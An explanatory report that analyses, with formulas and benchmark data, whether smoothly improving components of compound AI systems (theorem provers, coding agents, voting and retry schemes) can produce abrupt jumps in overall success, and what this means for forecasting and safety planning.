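# Whether smoothly improving AI components can produce abrupt jumps in combined capability

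## What would count as an abrupt jump?

A composite AI system consists of several components that work together on one task. One component is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can call on tools and specialist models, and the system often includes a checker for the output. Researchers often call this a "compound AI system", a term that, according to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), first appeared in a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software, whereas GPT-5 is a model.

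Components usually improve gradually from one version to the next, but the system they form may not. There are several arguments that a modest gain in one component can take a system from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. A well-known reply is that most such jumps come from how researchers score success. People disagree partly because they use "jump" to mean at least three different things.

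### One system and its components

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves theorems in Lean 4, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The system has four components. The reasoner is a general-purpose language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the strongest version of the system. The prover is a smaller model that specialises in writing Lean proofs. The verifier accepts or rejects each proof, and the retriever searches Lean's library of known theorems for results that might help.

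Given a theorem, the prover makes four attempts, and the system stops if the verifier accepts one of them. Otherwise the reasoner looks up relevant theorems, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and turns it into a Lean sketch whose intermediate claims still lack proofs. The system treats each claim as a separate theorem, and the prover makes four attempts at it. If they fail, the reasoner checks that the claim is true and provable, then tries to write a short proof itself. If that also fails, the system splits the claim again, up to five levels deep.

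The reasoner here is the orchestrator, the model that splits a task, hands the pieces to other components and combines the results. The scaffold, the fixed software around a model that runs its loop, memory and tool calls, sets the order of events. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness. Other provers divide the work in much the same way. For example, *OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses a planner, parallel workers and parallel verifiers.

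Results like Hilbert's on PutnamBench make people talk about jumps. PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition. With the same prover in both runs, Hilbert solved 88 of 660 problems (13.3%) when its reasoner was the open model gpt-oss-120b and 462 (70.0%) when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, swapping one model for a stronger one is hardly a gradual improvement, and Varambally and colleagues report no PutnamBench run with a reasoner of intermediate skill. The reasoner also writes some of the proofs, so better orchestration can't explain the whole gain. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that in such systems, orchestration can increase specialisation, parallel attempts and total resources used at the same time, so its contribution can be measured only by comparing systems at equal budget.

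A jump can also come from a new scaffold. *LEAP* (2026) reports that one raised general-purpose models from under 10% to 70% on a set of olympiad problems in Lean. Because the designers added something to the system, this jump is easier to explain than a jump that occurs while the design stays fixed and the components improve gradually.

### Steep, discontinuous, unforeseen

Someone who says that Hilbert "jumped" on PutnamBench might mean that the curve is steep, so a small improvement in the reasoner produces a large change in the success rate. They might mean that the curve is discontinuous, so the success rate would skip some values however finely one varied the reasoner's skill. Or they might mean that nobody predicted the change, which is a claim about forecasters and their methods.

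Writing on language models tends to combine abruptness and unpredictability under the word "emergence". The 2022 definition of emergent abilities (absent in smaller models, present in larger ones) already includes a claim about prediction, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats unpredictability and the size of the increase as separate parts of the concept. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the technical meaning of "emergence" in complexity science doesn't require an abrupt change. For example, fluid dynamics can describe a fluid without tracking its molecules, whether or not the fluid changes suddenly.

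Each of the three can hold without the others. For example, a steep curve can be continuous, and anyone who has measured its slope can forecast it with arithmetic.

A discontinuity can occur without the other features of an abrupt jump. Suppose a scaffold allows the reasoner to write proofs itself only after it passes 80% of a screening test. When the reasoner reaches 80%, the system's success rate might jump from 60% to 62%. Anyone who had read the code could have predicted this, and the overall rise from rare to near-certain success could still be gradual.

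The third case has happened in a mild form. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single numerical scale and finds that the best models improved roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The slope changed without a gap in the trend. The paper's search for a break in the historical data placed it in spring 2024, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That result is tentative, because on simulated data with no acceleration, the same method wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

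The first two claims need different evidence. Measurements can show that a change is steep, but no finite set of them can establish a discontinuity, because a steep enough continuous curve will pass through the same points. The case for a true discontinuity therefore has to rely on a mechanism that would produce one.

### The logistic curve and transition width

A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it can't rise in a straight line forever. The usual model is the logistic curve, an S shape that is flat near zero, steepest at 50% and flat again near 100%. Ho and colleagues write it as

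success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test and a the slope. When capability equals difficulty, success is 50%. If a(C − D) is 1, success is 73%; at 2 it is 88%, at 3 it is 95% and at 4 it is 98%. Below the midpoint the same numbers run in mirror image: 27%, 12%, 5%, 2%. So the first unit above the midpoint adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds 3.

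Rearranging the formula gives a(C − D) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. The right-hand side is the log-odds of p, and on that scale the S-curve becomes a straight line. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. A move from 90% to 99% is therefore about as large on this scale as one from 50% to 92%. Some recent benchmarks report scores on a log-odds scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), for example, rates coding agents at ten points per unit of log-odds.

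Measured in log-odds, Hilbert's stronger reasoner helped about equally on PutnamBench and on miniF2F, an easier benchmark of high-school competition problems. When Varambally and colleagues made the same swap of reasoners on miniF2F, success rose from 90.8% to 99.2%. That is a gain of 8 percentage points, against 57 on PutnamBench, but in log-odds the gains are 2.5 and 2.7. The PutnamBench gain looks dramatic in percentage points because the benchmark's difficulty happened to fall between the abilities of the two reasoners, where the S-curve is steep. The close match in log-odds may be partly luck, since the 99.2% rests on two failures in 244 problems, and one failure more or fewer would change the 2.5 to 2.1 or 3.2.

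The rest of this report measures steepness by transition width, which is how much a component must improve for the whole system to go from 10% to 90% success. The log-odds of 10% and 90% are about −2.2 and +2.2, so on a logistic curve the width is 4.39 divided by the slope. A discontinuity that spans that whole range has a width of zero.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its capabilities index applies the same formula to whole models. It gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Their transition widths are therefore about 55 and 21 index points. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so the gap between the two models is nearly as wide as the ARC-AGI transition but well under half as wide as the WeirdML one.

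Some of this steepness comes from the test. As *a benchmark is a sensor* points out, when a test's questions are all equally hard, scores change only within a narrow band of capability, while mixed difficulty spreads the change over a wider range. A composite system will therefore tend to show a sharper transition on a thousand near-identical tasks than on a varied workload.

### What is on the horizontal axis

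The same progress can look abrupt or gradual when plotted, depending on the unit used for the jump's width. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models gained 0.55 units each year. If algorithms stay the same, their fitted relation implies that this gain requires a 26-fold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The estimate ranges from 16-fold to nearly 100-fold, depending on which family of models the relation is taken from. The same gain corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time.

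The choice of axis matters even more for a component that is already good. Suppose the per-step success rate, the probability that one step of a task comes out right, rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the whole system's success rate rises from 10% to 90% as a result. The transition width is only 0.9 percentage points, which sounds abrupt. But it is also 2.3 units of log-odds, or a tenfold cut in errors, which might take a good deal of work. Log-odds is probably the fairer axis for judging whether a component improved "a little", since it doesn't compress differences near 100%. How much warning anyone will get depends on how long the transition takes in calendar time.

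### Release dates

Nobody sees the whole curve, because developers release models at intervals and each release supplies only one point. Suppose five models score 135, 140, 145, 150 and 155 on Epoch AI's index. Their expected ARC-AGI scores rise gradually, at roughly 10%, 25%, 48%, 72% and 88%. If developers release only the first and last models, the public record goes straight from 10% to 88%.

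In a much-cited example of emergence, recounted by Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The score rose most on the second step, but that step also spans a more than thirteenfold increase in size, with no model in between. Per doubling of size, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 1.9 on the first step and about 1.0 on the second. Three points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the log-odds calculated from the 1% score are unreliable, but these results don't support the idea of an abrupt jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

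PutnamBench has a denser record because Logical Intelligence, the company behind a later prover called Aleph, kept updating its results. The first update is *aleph prover* (2025), and the latest, *Aleph prover* (2026), reports a complete score.

| Date | System | Solved | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70.0% | Varambally and colleagues |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | 75.8% | Logical Intelligence |
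| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | 94.8% | Logical Intelligence |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | 99.4% | Logical Intelligence |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | 100% | Logical Intelligence |

Comparing only the Hilbert runs with gpt-oss-120b and the final row would show a jump from 13% to 100%. The rows between them fill in much of the climb but still leave a rise of 19 points in three weeks. Spending also rose, from an average of about $23 per solved problem in November to $68 in January. In the run that reached 100%, the company relaunched unsolved problems with budgets that rose from $100 to $1,000 and beyond.

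Coarse sampling weakens the evidence for discontinuities, but people who have to deal with the next release can still face an abrupt change. If the transition width is smaller than the usual improvement between two releases, the system can go from failing to succeeding in one release, however smooth the underlying curve is.

Safety planning depends heavily on abrupt jumps being rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's reasoning, assumes that general capabilities will show no large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort, though it sets no limit on speed in calendar time. On that assumption, a developer can test safeguards on today's systems, extrapolate to the next few, and build protections before a dangerous ability arrives. Less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, which at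 some point become impractical. The approach can still work if sudden gains are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and not so large that a model goes from incapable to reliable in a single step.

Their argument is mostly about models, and they acknowledge that it is weaker for composite systems. Many academic studies of scaling hold the scaffold fixed. If someone outside the company finds a better scaffold for a model already in public use, users could suddenly gain abilities that never went through safety testing.

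## How steep does success become when a task has many steps?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a March 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that such models are therefore doomed to fail on long outputs. If each token has a small chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially with its length.

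Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Let a task have n steps, and let p be the per-step success rate. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, then

success = p × p × … × p = p^n

To find the longest task that a system completes with probability s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms, which gives n ln(p) = ln(s). The horizon H, measured in steps, is therefore

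H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 50%, a system that gets 90% of steps right has a horizon of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy the horizon is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Raising per-step accuracy by half a percentage point adds about a third of a step to the 90% system's horizon and 69 steps to the 99% system's.

For this reason, Sinha and colleagues argue, benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For the horizon to double five times, from 1 step to 32, the per-step success rate has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 points, and the last requires only 2.

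LeCun's argument assumes that the error rate stays fixed as the task gets longer, while the optimistic version assumes that the error rate falls. Both use the same formula, which gives how low the error rate must be for a long task to succeed but can't determine on its own whether long tasks are out of reach.

### A 22-fold fall in errors

The table gives the per-step success rate that a system needs to complete tasks of different lengths.

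| Steps | For 10% success | For 50% | For 90% | Rise from 10% to 90%, in points | Fall in error rate | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80 | 9-fold | 4.4 |
| 10 | 79.4% | 93.3% | 99.0% | 19.5 | 20-fold | 3.2 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.2 | 22-fold | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.93% | 99.99% | 0.22 | 22-fold | 3.1 |

As tasks get longer, raising success from 10% to 90% takes a smaller and smaller percentage-point rise in per-step reliability, but the required reduction in the per-step error rate levels off at about 22-fold. If ε is the per-step error rate, 1 − p, then ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, so p^n is close to e^(−nε). Success is therefore 10% when nε is about 2.30 and 90% when nε is about 0.105. For any given n, the ratio of the two error rates is ln(0.1) / ln(0.9), or about 22. A million-step task needs about the same proportional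 improvement as a hundred-step task, but at a far lower error rate.

The log-odds column shows the same pattern. The transition width narrows by about 30%, from 4.4 for one step to 3.1 for very long tasks, and nearly all of that narrowing happens within the first ten steps. Beyond that, extra steps move the curve towards higher reliability but barely make it steeper.

A 22-fold fall in errors usually takes a while. If errors halve every four months, it takes about 18 months. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of training compute, it takes about 480 times as much compute.

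The curve can still surprise people because of its shape near zero. Halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the number of steps, which is to take the square root of the success rate. With successive halvings, a system that starts at 0.01% goes to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. At 1%, an evaluator who runs 50 test tasks will more likely than not see no successes. Four halvings later, the system completes three-quarters of its tasks. High reliability takes more improvement, since errors must fall 3.3-fold to raise the success rate from 10% to 50% and a further 6.6-fold to raise it from 50% to 90%.

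### One lagging step

In a composite system, different components do different steps at different success rates, and the overall success rate is the product of the rates for all the steps. If a component does k of the steps, its rate appears in the product k times, so a model that writes every line of a long program affects overall success much more than a tool that the system calls once.

In such a product, a gain at one step is multiplied by the success rates of all the other steps. Suppose four steps succeed 95% of the time each and the fifth succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that the first four all succeed is 81%, so the whole task succeeds 8% of the time. Raising the fifth step to 90% raises the task's success rate to 73%. If the other four steps each succeeded only half the time, the same improvement would raise it from 0.6% to 5.6%.

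If all five steps start at 10% and developers raise them to 95% one at a time, whole-task success rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.09%, 0.9%, 8% and finally 77%. Each improvement multiplies success by 9.5, but the last one accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the final score. Anyone who tracks only whole-task success will credit the last component with a breakthrough that depended equally on the other four.

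If only the lagging step improves, whole-task success rises linearly with that step's success rate. If the step takes two years to climb from 10% to 90%, the improvement in the whole task is spread over the same two years. Whole-task success jumps only when the step itself improves suddenly, for example because someone replaces the tool that performs it.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a task with many steps on which the success rate stayed near zero. Wang had coding agents improve the software of a simulated household robot over 123 rounds. The agents wrote new skills and installed outside models, and each change had to pass physical tests in simulation. The target task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, took roughly 15 steps.

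The robot never completed the fridge task. In the later part of the project, more than half of its attempts failed at the first step and almost none got past the fourth. In round 118 the agents produced a grasp that beat the old one in repeated comparisons on scenes they had not seen, but the next five rounds brought no success on any task. If, for example, 2% of attempts reach the grasp, raising its success rate from 50% to 90% can add at most 0.8 percentage points to the overall success rate.

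Wang also writes task success as a product, but measures each step's success rate only over the attempts that reached it, so the product is exact even if the steps aren't independent. Multiplying the earlier rates also gives the share of attempts that reach a late step. If few do, the agents get few failures to learn from and few chances to test a repair. Almost all the changes that passed the tests improved perception, the first thing each task required.

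Wang's record shows the flat part of the curve, where components improve but the whole does not. It doesn't show a jump at the end, because the robot kept failing to identify "the top shelf". An existing vision-language model identified that shelf correctly in all four recorded camera views that Wang tried. The agents had installed models of this type, but the robot's code never called them. Fixing that step probably wouldn't have raised the success rate much, because the later steps had barely been tested. The example with four steps at 95% assumes that the rest of the chain already works.

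### Errors in a running sum

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step. To test this, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

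The first experiment covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which received one word per turn and had no room to reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though most did about equally well on the first step.

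When tested on lookups or additions alone, the models stayed almost perfect over many turns. The errors appeared when they had to combine the two and keep the total up to date. In a composite system, per-step success rates measured on isolated components could easily be too high for the formula for the same reason, because those tests leave out the work of carrying results from one step to the next.

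Accuracy also fell as the turns went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest it arises because models learn to produce likely continuations, and an error-filled record makes another error likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

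In this experiment, a run fails at its first mistake, so mistakes that make later ones more likely do not shorten the horizon. They matter in tasks where a run can recover from a mistake, because the later mistakes make it harder to return to a correct state. Small early differences can then grow into large differences in the final result.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible causes. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern, and each new turn starts without the reasoning from earlier ones. Showing models only the most recent turns also helped. Asking them to check their own totals gave mixed results, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

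Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could do no more than six additions. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could do over 100. The table shows the longest sums that four reasoning models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time, and the error rate implied by the horizon formula.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors |
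|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

If these error rates were constant, Gemini 2.5 Pro would get each step right 99.81% of the time and GPT-5 99.99%, so the two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single additions. On a benchmark of sums with about 1,240 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro would succeed 10% of the time and GPT-5 88%. These numbers are rough because Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 trials per frontier model.

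### Failures that cluster

In real projects, unlike in a running sum, some steps are much harder than others, and a bad early decision can spoil everything after it. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured this in *Multi-step SWE* using 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps (8.3 on average). One task asks for an interpreter for the programming language Lua, first for version 5.1 and then for each later version up to 5.5. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from the code the agent left after the previous step. The agent solves the task only if it passes every step.

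The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps and solved 18.5% of tasks. If it had passed or failed each step independently, it would have solved about 1% of tasks of average length, and no more than 6% even if every task had only five steps. Its failures were therefore concentrated in some attempts, while others had none.

Across all nine models, steps passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step but only 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Differences between strong and weak models explain little of that gap. If each model had passed every step independently at its own average rate, the figures would have been about 40% and 33%.

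The rest could come from damage carried forward in the code, or from some tasks being hard from start to finish. Zeng and colleagues can't yet separate these two causes. To do so, they would have to start each step from a correct version of the earlier work, which they leave for future research.

Clustering, where steps in the same task tend to pass or fail together, makes the curve flatter. If all the steps passed or failed together, the whole task would succeed as often as a single step, however long it was. The benchmark is much of the way to that extreme. From Grok 4.7, the weakest model, to Claude Opus 5.5, the share of steps passed rises about fourfold, from 13.9% to 56.8%, and the share of tasks solved rises about thirteenfold, from 1.4% to 18.5%. With five independent steps, the same gain per step would have multiplied the solve rate by more than a thousand. The solve rate grows roughly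 as the step pass rate to the power of 1.8, so by this measure a chain of eight steps behaves like a chain of two.

Agents also often didn't notice that they had failed, so they had no reason to go back and fix their mistakes. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete without naming any problem. Most models typically stopped with more than an hour of their time limit left.

### Recovery

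In the formula, every mistake is final, but agents can often undo their mistakes. If a system repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the rate of unrepaired mistakes is ε(1 − r), which replaces ε in the formula. A system that repairs 90% of its mistakes performs like one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none.

If r stays fixed while the components improve, recovery shifts the curve without changing its steepness. If r improves too, the curve gets steeper. Suppose the error rate and the share of mistakes left unrepaired both halve every four months. The rate of unrepaired mistakes then falls fourfold every four months, and success climbs from 10% to 90% in about 9 months instead of 18. Developers can build recovery into the scaffold with checkers, votes and retries.

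Some evidence suggests that recovery from errors has improved separately from ordinary accuracy. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises whole tasks and is rewarded for success. They scored the next action each version chose in identical situations. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game.

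The result reversed when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, with the trained version doing better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of game situations. It also went on to finish the task more often (38.5% against 22.9% in coding, and 51.3% against 38.6% in the game). During training on the coding task, the average reward for complete attempts rose by 0.33 while the average reward for single steps fell by 0.10. Anyone forecasting from the single-step average would have predicted that the model was getting worse.

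This kind of gain needs enough turns to take effect. Under a tight turn limit, the trained model lost its advantage and fell behind on some tasks. A scaffold that allows more turns could therefore reveal an improvement that a stricter one had hidden.

An earlier comparison suggests the same. In a study from the research organisation METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed attempts by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. The samples are small, and o1 failed on harder tasks.

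### Half-lives and time horizons

METR measures time horizons on tasks, most of which skilled people were timed doing. These tasks have no agreed number of steps, but the formula has a version for continuous time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. This is its chance of failing in the next minute of work, measured in human working time, if it has succeeded so far. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

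Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 of its 50% horizon, or about a third, for every agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across all the AI models they tested, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons.

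Success on tasks of a fixed length rises less steeply in METR's measurements than it would with a constant hazard rate. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The 80% horizon is then 4^(1/β) times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the horizon has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β) for success to go from 10% to 90%. The measured gaps between the two horizons are fourfold to sixfold, which means 81-fold to about 290-fold growth, compared with 22-fold for a constant hazard rate. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 44 to 57 months with the measured gaps and about 31 months with a constant hazard rate.

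The gap has not clearly closed since. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's curves in November. In the newer set of 228 tasks, the gap is at least fourfold for 19 of 20 models. In the older set of 170 tasks, it is below fourfold for 15 of 32 models, and the slopes for o3 and GPT-5 imply gaps of about 3.7-fold and 3.5-fold. The gap is hard to know for the strongest current models because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

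One explanation for the wide gap is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard, or risk of failure at each moment, is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted this correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, citing values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

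Task horizons at very high reliability remain much harder to estimate. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, although the two curves fit the data about equally well.

But the hazard might not decline during any individual task. Suppose that half of the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 5 hours. Overall, the agent's 50% horizon is about an hour and its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. The first is about 4.5 times the second, although the hazard is constant within every task, because most failures on short tasks come from the hard group and most successes on long tasks come from the easy group. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao has now proved that METR's curves can't rule it out, because any such curve with β of 1 or less could come from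 a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks whose hazard rises.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of some length. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed half the time.

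The data lie between these extremes. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solves about a third, never solves another third and sometimes solves the rest. Zhao cites a count by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be about 60%.

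Zhao used such repeats to estimate how success changes with length after allowing for differences in difficulty. None of the main analyses showed the hazard falling within tasks. For all five leading models in the older data, they pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, this result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It disappears when the analysis keeps only tasks that people attempted while being timed. A rising hazard might mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

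If these estimates are right, a single task can switch from failure to success much faster than a benchmark average does. For the leading models, Zhao's median estimate of 1/k is 0.52 in the newer data and 0.39 in the older. Suppose a better model affects a task as shortening it would, and horizons double every seven months. Success on a single task then rises from 10% to 90% as the time horizon grows about fivefold over 16 months (newer data) or threefold over 12 months (older data). The same rise in the average over many tasks of that length would take 44 months or more. If only tasks with measured human times are included, the median 1/k across all 20 models in the newer data is 0.78, and the horizon must grow about elevenfold for the same rise on a single task.

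## Can checking, voting and retrying create a true threshold?

When every step of a long task has to succeed, per-step errors must fall about 22-fold to raise the task's success rate from 10% to 90%. A system that attempts each step several times can achieve the same gain with a much smaller improvement, because voting or checking can turn a small advantage on one attempt into near-certainty about the step.

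### Leading by k votes

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a voting rule in which a model answers the same small question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single vote is correct, and suppose that all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, which is the worst case. The rule then picks the correct answer with probability

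step success = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Swapping every correct vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead into one that ends with the rival k ahead. The original sequence has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. That ratio is the same for every such pair, so it gives the odds that the correct answer wins. Voting therefore multiplies the log-odds that a single vote is correct by k.

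The transition width for one step therefore shrinks from 4.4 to 4.4/k. With k = 3, raising p from 40% to 60% raises the step's success rate from 23% to 77%. With k = 10, the same improvement raises it from 1.7% to 98.3%. If p is below 50%, voting makes the step less reliable than a single answer. This crossover can fall below 50% when wrong votes are spread over many answers, since the correct answer then only has to be the most common one.

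For any finite required lead k, the curve is still smooth, and it jumps at p = 50% only if k is infinite. When p is close to 50%, the lead drifts back and forth and a decision takes about k² votes on average, so a curve ten times steeper than a single vote gives needs about 100 votes per step. When p is higher, the average is close to k / (2p − 1), or about three votes for k = 3 and p = 99%.

Raising success on a long task from 10% to 90% normally requires a 22-fold fall in the error rate per step. If each step is instead decided by voting until one answer leads by three votes (k = 3), and errors are already rare, a 2.8-fold fall (the cube root of 22) is enough. If errors halve every four months, the climb then takes about 6 months instead of 18. The lead needed grows slowly with the length of the task. When each vote has a 99% chance of being correct (p = 99%), a lead of 2 is enough for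 90% success over a thousand steps, and a lead of 4 is enough over a million.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tried the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments that they cite, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

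Their system made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. With k = 3, it completed every move without an error.

Most responses had an error rate of around 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system without voting would almost certainly fail within ten thousand moves. According to the formula, requiring a three-vote lead would raise the chance of finishing all the moves to about 99.9%.

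The experiment shows that voting can make a long task reliable, but it doesn't show how abruptly success rises as models improve, because only one model attempted the full puzzle. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well, since the researchers supplied the strategy, the steps were obvious, and any two correct answers matched exactly.

Voting on larger pieces of work is much harder. If each vote covered 1,000 moves, the formula predicts a cost more than 10,000 times as high at p = 99%, because hardly any two attempts would agree on the whole sequence. Voting on entire reports or programs therefore can't be expected to bring the same gain unless the system can recognize answers that look different but are equivalent.

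### Retrying until a checker accepts

With a reliable checker, a single correct attempt is enough. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the system makes up to 10 independent attempts at each, and the checker is never wrong. A step fails only if all 10 attempts fail, so

task success = (1 − (1 − p)^10)^1000

The chance of completing a thousand-step task rises from 10% to 90% as p, the chance that a single attempt at a step succeeds, rises from about 0.455 to about 0.60. Even at 0.60, the component still fails two attempts in five.

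Unlike voting, retrying has no fixed threshold, because any success rate above zero is sufficient with enough attempts. With 100 attempts per step, overall success rises from 10% to 90% as the success rate per attempt, p, rises from 5.9% to 8.8%. Adding attempts mostly moves this transition to lower p and hardly sharpens it. Its width in log-odds falls from 0.58 with 10 attempts to 0.43 with 100, and no number of attempts would bring it below about 0.41.

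Suppose the checker accepts a fraction a of wrong attempts. If the system retries until the checker accepts an attempt, the odds that this attempt is correct are p / ((1 − p)a). The checker therefore adds a fixed amount, ln(1/a), to the log-odds, whereas voting multiplies them. Adding a fixed amount shifts the curve without changing its steepness.

The table compares these methods on a 1,000-step task. The second and third columns show how often a single vote or attempt must succeed for the whole task to succeed 10% and 90% of the time.

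| Method | For 10% | For 90% | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 99.77% | 99.99% | 3.1 |
| Voting, lead of 3 | 88.3% | 95.5% | 1.0 |
| Voting, lead of 10 | 64.7% | 71.4% | 0.3 |
| 10 attempts, perfect checker | 45.5% | 60.0% | 0.6 |
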